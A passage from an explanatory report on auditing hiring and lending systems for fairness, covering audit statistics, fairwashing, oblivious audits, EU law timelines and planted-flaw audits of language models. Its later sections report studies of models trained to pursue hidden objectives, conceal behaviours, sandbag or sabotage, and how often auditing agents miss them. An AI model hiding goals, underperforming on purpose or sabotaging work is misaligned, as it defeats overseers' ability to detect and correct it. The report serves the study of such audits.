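To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates that each group could have. If *x* applicants have no recorded sex, women's true selection rate must lie in this range:

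women selected / (women who applied + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (women selected + *x*) / (women who applied + *x*)

The lower limit assumes that all the applicants of unknown sex were women and that the tool rejected them all. For example, a tool might select 250 of 500 men and 180 of 400 women, with 100 more applicants of unknown sex. The men's rate is 50% throughout.

| Assumption about the 100 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
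|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 180/400 = 45% | 0.90 |
| All women, all rejected | 180/500 = 36% | 0.72 |
| 44 women, as among the known applicants, all rejected | 180/444 = 41% | 0.81 |

Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 under the assumption in the second row, and 28% under the milder assumption in the third. Both assumptions are pessimistic because they count every unknown applicant in the group as rejected by the tool.

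An auditor could easily narrow the range, because the employer knows which of these people the tool selected, even if it doesn't know their sex. If the tool selected 45 of the 100, women's rate would still be 45% if all 100 were women. The ratio could still fall as low as 0.73, but only if all 55 people the tool rejected were women and all 45 it selected were men. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rate for applicants whose details are missing, which the law doesn't require.

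The law also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), found that employers had omitted a fifth of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

### Employers that publish nothing

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each, as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool.

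These numbers don't show how many employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, for instance because the employer gives the tool's output more weight than any other criterion. Two employers could use the same software and correctly reach different conclusions about whether they need an audit. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may believe its tool is exempt, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

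Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. One possible reason is that employers are more willing to publish good results. For example, if 50 of 100 audited tools do well and 50 do badly, and employers publish all the good results but only five of the bad ones, 50 of the 55 published audits (91%) will look good. There is some evidence for this explanation. Auditors interviewed for a companion study, Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a low ratio, because publishing it could help someone sue them for discrimination.

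Groves and colleagues also found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, so even an auditor who wants to be thorough may have to work with whatever the company provides.

The city has done little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement of the law "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to its hotline, 75% never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. These potential cases concern whether employers followed the audit rules, not whether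 their tools discriminated. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate.

### What a finite audit leaves open

Even a careful audit with complete data covers only a limited number of decisions at one time. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, worked out how unfair a company's system could become afterwards if the company replaced its model with one that gave the same answers for everyone the auditor had checked. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' selection rates. In the worst case, they proved, this gap can grow by at least

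(*N* − *B*) / size of the larger group

where *B* is the number of people the auditor checked. *N* is the number of decisions that would have to change to make the gap as large as possible. It counts everyone in the favoured group whom the original model rejected, plus everyone in the other group whom it selected.

If two groups have 1,000 people each and half of each group is selected, *N* is 500 + 500 = 1,000, and an audit of 200 people allows a gap of (1,000 − 200)/1,000 = 0.8. For example, the auditor might check 100 rejected people from group A and 100 selected people from group B. The new model has to repeat those 200 decisions, but it could select the other 900 in A and reject the other 900 in B. The selection rates would then be 90% and 10%, and the audit certificate would still be accurate about everyone it covered.

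This is the best the auditor can do with 200 checks, because all of them went to people whose decisions the company would want to change. With a random sample, only about half the checks would go to such people, which would allow a gap of about 0.9. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, the auditor would have to check 900 well-chosen people.

The worst case is far from typical. It requires a company that wants to discriminate as much as possible, knows which 200 applicants the auditor checked, and can build a model that keeps their answers the same while changing any others. Ordinary models can't do this freely, because a change that affects one applicant usually affects similar ones. When Verma and colleagues searched two common types of model for the most biased replacement, the gaps were consistently smaller than the theoretical figure. They shrank further as the audit grew, but didn't disappear.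 A company that selected 90% of one group and 10% of another would also have trouble hiding it.

If the company is honest and still uses the model that the auditor tested, the main limit is sampling error. When a random sample of 100 people from each group shows equal selection rates near 50%, the difference between the rates has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The true rates could be 57% and 43%, an impact ratio of 0.75, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. So the audit makes a very large gap unlikely, but it can't establish that the tool meets the rule. The certificate alone also doesn't show that the company still uses the tested model.

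### Detecting fairwashing

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that a company can manipulate either explanations or audit samples to make an unfair model appear fair, a practice called fairwashing. Auditors have several ways to look for it.

One check is to compare how well an explanation fits different groups. Companies sometimes explain a complicated model with a simple rule that imitates it. The rule's *fidelity* is the share of cases in which it gives the same decision as the model. Suppose a rule matches a lender's model for 490 of 500 men and 410 of 500 women. Its overall fidelity is 90%, but it is 98% for men and only 82% for women. If the rule approves the other 90 women and the model declines them, the rule makes the lender appear to approve 90 more women than it does.

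A difference in fidelity between groups is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove deceit. A rule fitted in good faith may describe a smaller group less accurately because there were fewer examples to fit it to. Equal fidelity doesn't rule out deceit either, since the rule's errors might favour one group and count against the other. The auditor should therefore also compare the rule's approval rate with the model's in each group.

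A second approach prevents the company from knowing which answers count. Godinot and colleagues propose an audit with these steps:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of test cases.
2. The company records its model's decision on every case and locks the records cryptographically, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor looks up a random sample of the decisions, using an encryption method that keeps the company from learning which ones.
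4. The sample includes a few check cases for which the auditor already has the model's normal answer from another source, such as the company's public service. If a recorded answer differs, the auditor has caught a falsified one.

If the company falsified a share *f* of the answers, the chance that *k* check cases reveal it is

1 − (1 − *q* × *f*)ᵏ

where *q* is the probability that the company can't recognise a check case and avoid it. With *f* at 5% and *q* at 0.8, five check cases catch the company 18% of the time and fifty catch it 87% of the time.

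Hiding the sample helps because a company that doesn't know which answers count must falsify more of them to be confident of passing even with an unlucky draw. Suppose the sample is 400 from a set of 2,000, with two equal groups, and the company wants to hide a gap of 10 percentage points with a 95% chance of passing. By Godinot and colleagues' formula, it would falsify about 15% of the answers, compared with 5% if it knew the sample. Five check cases would then catch it 48% of the time instead of 18%.

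That is probably too optimistic. The formula gives a number of false answers that would be enough to pass, but fewer could also be enough. With selection rates near 50%, an ordinary sampling calculation puts the share of false answers at about 9% and the chance of detection at about 30%. The audit protects even less against a company willing to risk failing.

When Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to data on credit, reoffending and hate speech, hiding the sample often roughly doubled the calculated chance of detection. On the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up only 8% of cases, detection remained very unlikely even with fifty check cases. The method is fast, taking under four seconds per lookup for the largest set they timed. But a regulator has to be able to impose it, and it tests the company's answers only at the time of the audit.

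Data that the company doesn't control can fill part of this gap. After an audit, a regulator could collect a random sample of real decisions from applicants themselves. If the selection rates had moved to 90% and 10%, a few dozen decisions would reveal the change. Researchers can also test a live system from outside, as Imana and colleagues did by buying paired advertising campaigns from Meta. By contrast, the journalists who examined Amsterdam's welfare model had to rely on totals the city calculated. Independent data are often expensive, and applicants who agree to share their results may not be typical, but the company can't choose which decisions are included.

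### What the law accepts

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns someone down to give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific and must be the main ones the lender actually used, so it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a certain score. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and according to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

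The rule requires a faithful explanation but not a complete one. A letter that gives "debt payments too high for income" as the reason can be lawful without telling the applicant how much debt to pay off or whether something else would still have barred the loan. A regulator also cannot tell from the letter whether debt was a main reason. A lender that chose its reasons by attribution score might send a different letter if it switched from SHAP to LIME. If a language model wrote the letter, it might cite facts it never had or give vaguer reasons to applicants from minority areas, as Agarwal and colleagues found.

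The European Union's AI Act is broader. Article 86 covers decisions that significantly affect someone and are based on the output of a "high-risk" system, a category that includes many tools for hiring and for assessing credit. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article includes no method for checking that an explanation is faithful, and a clear chain of thought could still omit what determined the outcome.

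It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, confirms that the Act applies only in part until 2028. Article 86 is separate from the technical duties placed on developers, but it covers only high-risk systems. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can invoke it before December 2027.

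As adopted in 2024, the Act also lets developers of hiring and credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. A bank could then buy a credit-scoring tool whose CE mark, the EU's mark of conformity, is based on the developer's own assessment.

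## Which checks separate sound systems from those that only look sound?

When 80% of flawed lending models passed a check, a pass lowered the chance that a model was flawed only from 10% to 8.6%. If 10% of the flawed models passed instead, a pass would lower that chance to about 1.2%. Out of every 1,000 models, 855 sound ones and 10 flawed ones would pass, so 10 of the 865 passing models would be flawed.

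Anyone relying on a check therefore needs to know how often flawed systems pass it. That rate is hard to measure on deployed systems, because nobody has a list of which ones are flawed. The most direct solution is to build flawed systems on purpose and run the check on them.

### Planted flaws

In a planted-flaw exercise, one team trains a known fault into a language model and another team, or an AI agent, tries to find it. Researchers call the altered model a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory animals.

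In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to hide that aim. Three of four human teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). People can attempt such an audit only once because they then know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that could repeat it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent succeeded 13% of the time. It tended to stick to its early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success, and an outside auditor often has neither. Anthropic also used this audit to develop the agent, so these rates may be too high.

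Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger test with 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in four ways, which gave 56 models, and trained every model not to reveal its behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times per set of tools. It made ten guesses about the behaviour at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

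The last column below uses these results in the lender's calculation, on the assumption that 10% of models are flawed, 95% of sound models pass, and a flawed model passes whenever the agent misses its flaw.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% | 7.0% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% | 4.7% |
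| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% | 5.2% |
| Summaries from a standard automated safety test | 30.9% | 7.5% |
| Replies altered by pushing the model's activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% | 8.3% |

Making a model write the user's message can expose what the model learned in training. One model, which gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent investigating it then tested how the model treated such users. The honesty tool hurt the agent's investigations because models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

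The 95% in this calculation is a guess, because every model in the test had a planted flaw. An agent that makes ten guesses might also name a fault in a sound model. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest kind, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

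In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own unusual behaviour. With it, the agent succeeded 59% of the time on the same 56 models, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. The advantage may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for their own best tool. On a replica of the 2025 model, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 planted habits but not the objective that explained them, which was to please the reward model.

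Exercises that include sound models also measure false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors tried to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities. With a budget of 160 person-hours, they classified one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. After 80 more hours, they classified two of the five correctly.

A test of Anthropic's own pre-release audit went better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. A researcher working with an auditing agent distinguished these three from two sound models within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores alone exposed one saboteur. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations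 individually, but they barely affected averages over thousands of conversations. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

Catching three flawed models out of three is limited evidence that an audit works. If an audit misses a share *m* of flawed models, it catches all *n* of those it is tested on with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. An audit that missed 63% of flawed models would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. To rule out a miss rate above 10% with 95% confidence, an audit would have to catch 29 out of 29.

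In the study closest to the lender's problem, *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases in medical models. Some models diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, while others treated young patients more aggressively or gave Asian patients lower doses. An AI agent audited 163 of these models. It described the racial bias best and the age bias worst, even though it began each audit with ten examples of the model's biased answers. The more often a model's chain of thought openly used the bias, the better the agent did with ordinary questioning (a correlation of 0.79). Such an audit is therefore weakest when the model's chain of thought doesn't mention the bias.

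### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

A miss rate measured on planted flaws applies to natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that they are. The study compared the activations of 33 finetuned models with those of the originals on unrelated web text. The differences revealed the subject of the finetuning. For example, they pointed to baking when a model had been trained on false facts about baking, even though the text was about other things. An agent that saw these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the finetuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. A bias that a model picks up from millions of ordinary documents may leave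 no such trace.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used different training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models with about a billion parameters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit displayed it about equally often. A tool that describes a model's activations in words identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. When the researchers added the habit during a stage of the model's original training, which is probably closer to how natural flaws arise, the rate was about 11%.

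A difference of that size could undo most of the benefit of a good check. Suppose an audit catches 90% of planted flaws, and a system that passes still has a 1.2% chance of being flawed. If natural flaws are two and a half times harder to catch, as the imitated habits were, the audit catches only 36% of them, and a system that passes has a 7.0% chance of being flawed.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to conceal the behaviour, whereas a lending model that picked up a religious bias by accident has had no such training. Other planted flaws barely show up in the model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from the AuditBench collection. Only seven showed the intended behaviour in more than half of the relevant tests and clearly more often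 than an unaltered model. An audit may miss the flaw in one of the other six because there was little to find.

The main difficulty is building enough flawed models. A lender that rents a language model usually can't retrain it, but it can plant a bias through instructions in the prompt, as Arcuschin's team did to test its automated search. The lender would then know how well its check catches that kind of bias, but not kinds it hadn't thought to plant.

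### Predicting the next answer

An explanation of one decision should help a reader foresee similar ones. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a test:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same data that differs in one or two facts.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original answer and guesses what the first model will say about the similar case.
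4. The predictor guesses again with the explanation in view.
5. The first model answers the similar case, and the researchers score both guesses.

The result is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that explanations mislead.

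Explanations helped predict the answers of all 18 models in the study, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, with gains of 11–37%. Chains of thought led to the same conclusion as explanations written for users. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always repeat their own answers. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 36%, and even perfect knowledge of its most likely answers would have raised it to only 78%.

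Much of the benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from a different developer's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7–4.3 percentage points, from about 30–36% to 28–33%. So the model's own explanation contained some information that the other model's lacked, but the replacement still provided about nine tenths of the gain. This doesn't prove that the explanations are unfaithful, since different models may decide for similar reasons.

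In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It didn't swerve, citing a principle of not intervening. When the men and women switched places, it swerved into the men.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test on general-knowledge questions, with both people and models as predictors. Explanations helped both, but the improvement varied with the predictor and with how the researchers had altered the questions. It was about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted well without explanations. Gains for two systems are therefore comparable only if the predictors and the questions are the same.

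The test is easy to run because it requires only the ability to query the model, but it measures average behaviour and can miss a small bias. Suppose that changing an applicant's religion changes the lender's decision in 6% of counterfactual pairs. Whether or not readers see an explanation that cites the applicant's debts, they will predict no change and be right 94% of the time. The explanation's gain on these pairs is therefore zero, and they would hardly affect an average over thousands of other pairs.

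Mayne and colleagues partly addressed this by checking which changed facts were associated with misleading explanations. When models guessed people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made such explanations more common, but changes in race, sex or age did not. This result favours written explanations, although it may not hold for loan decisions. A lender could run the same check on its own applications.

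### Models simple enough to read

A lender could also use a model that doesn't need a separate explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause serious harm, and that developers should instead build models people can understand. When a model only adds up points, as Smart Check did, the list of points includes every factor the model used.

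*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model, though the usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. It says developers should always try to build a readable model that is as accurate as an opaque one, and that most people don't try. It also counts a model as opaque if its owner keeps the calculation secret, so a simple scorecard doesn't help applicants or auditors if the vendor won't disclose it.

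A readable model lets the lender confirm that religion isn't an input, but other failures are still possible. If one branch records a default after 30 days without payment and another after 90, the model may learn to penalise customers of the first branch. The lender can see the penalty but can't tell from the model whether it reflects riskier customers or the branch's earlier cutoff.

The population can also change. If 30% of past borrowers with less than two years in their job defaulted, compared with 20% of the rest, a penalty for short employment makes sense. But if a large employer then opens nearby, many reliable workers will have new jobs, and the lender will reject them because of the same penalty.

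Building a readable model also takes work, because someone has to turn bank statements and letters into a short list of facts. If a language model does this job, the old problem returns, because the language model may describe the same letter differently depending on the name at the top.

### A pilot that can fail

Bad labels and changed populations show up only when someone compares decisions with what happens afterwards. A lender can do that in stages, so that a faulty model affects few people before anyone notices:

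1. **Silent running.** The model scores every application, but loan officers decide without seeing its scores.
2. **Random assignment.** A random half of a limited number of applications goes to officers who use the model, and the rest goes through the old process.
3. **Expansion.** More applications go to the model only if the results meet conditions that the lender wrote down beforehand.

Silent running is cheap and shows where the model and the officers disagree, but not how officers behave once they see its advice. Random assignment provides a comparison group that faces the same economy in the same months. Suppose the pilot finds these rates of wrongly declining creditworthy applicants:

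| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the model | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Old process | 9% | 22% | 13 points |

The old process has a wider gap than the model's 10 points, so going back to it would leave group B worse off. Without this comparison, the model's gap would look like a reason to drop it.

Calculating these rates requires knowing which declined applicants would have repaid. The lender can find out by approving a random sample of the people it would otherwise turn down. If it lends to 100 of them and 45 default, at a loss of $8,000 each, the information costs $360,000, less the interest from those who repay.

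The pilot also needs enough people in each subgroup. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 20%, the lender needs about 200 creditworthy applicants with known outcomes in each group. To detect a 3.7-percentage-point gap in approvals, the size of the religious bias in Claude Sonnet 4, it needs about 2,700 applicants in each group. Smart Check's pilot covered about 1,600 people in total.

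A stopping rule should specify the metric, the groups, the size of gap that ends the pilot, the review dates and who has the authority to stop it. Without one, a team that has spent years on a model can easily find reasons to continue. But frequent checks increase the risk of stopping a fair system by chance. If the lender tests for a gap five times at the usual 5% significance level and stops at the first positive result, it will stop a fair system about 14% of the time. Using a 1% level at each review keeps that risk to at most 5%.

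A small pilot can miss a large gap, so finding no statistically significant gap isn't enough to justify expansion. The lender could decide in advance to tolerate a gap of at most 5 points, and expand only if the measured gap plus its margin of error is within that limit. A measured gap of 2 points, give or take 6, would fail because the true gap could be 8.

Even a good pilot exposes real applicants to a model that may be unfair, and it can't compare groups that the lender doesn't record. Loans take years to repay, so the lender may have to judge by early missed payments, which could mislead as cost did when it was used to measure illness. The results also describe only the model and applicants at the time of the pilot. Keeping a small comparison group afterward would reveal later changes, but some applicants would still go through whichever process is worse.
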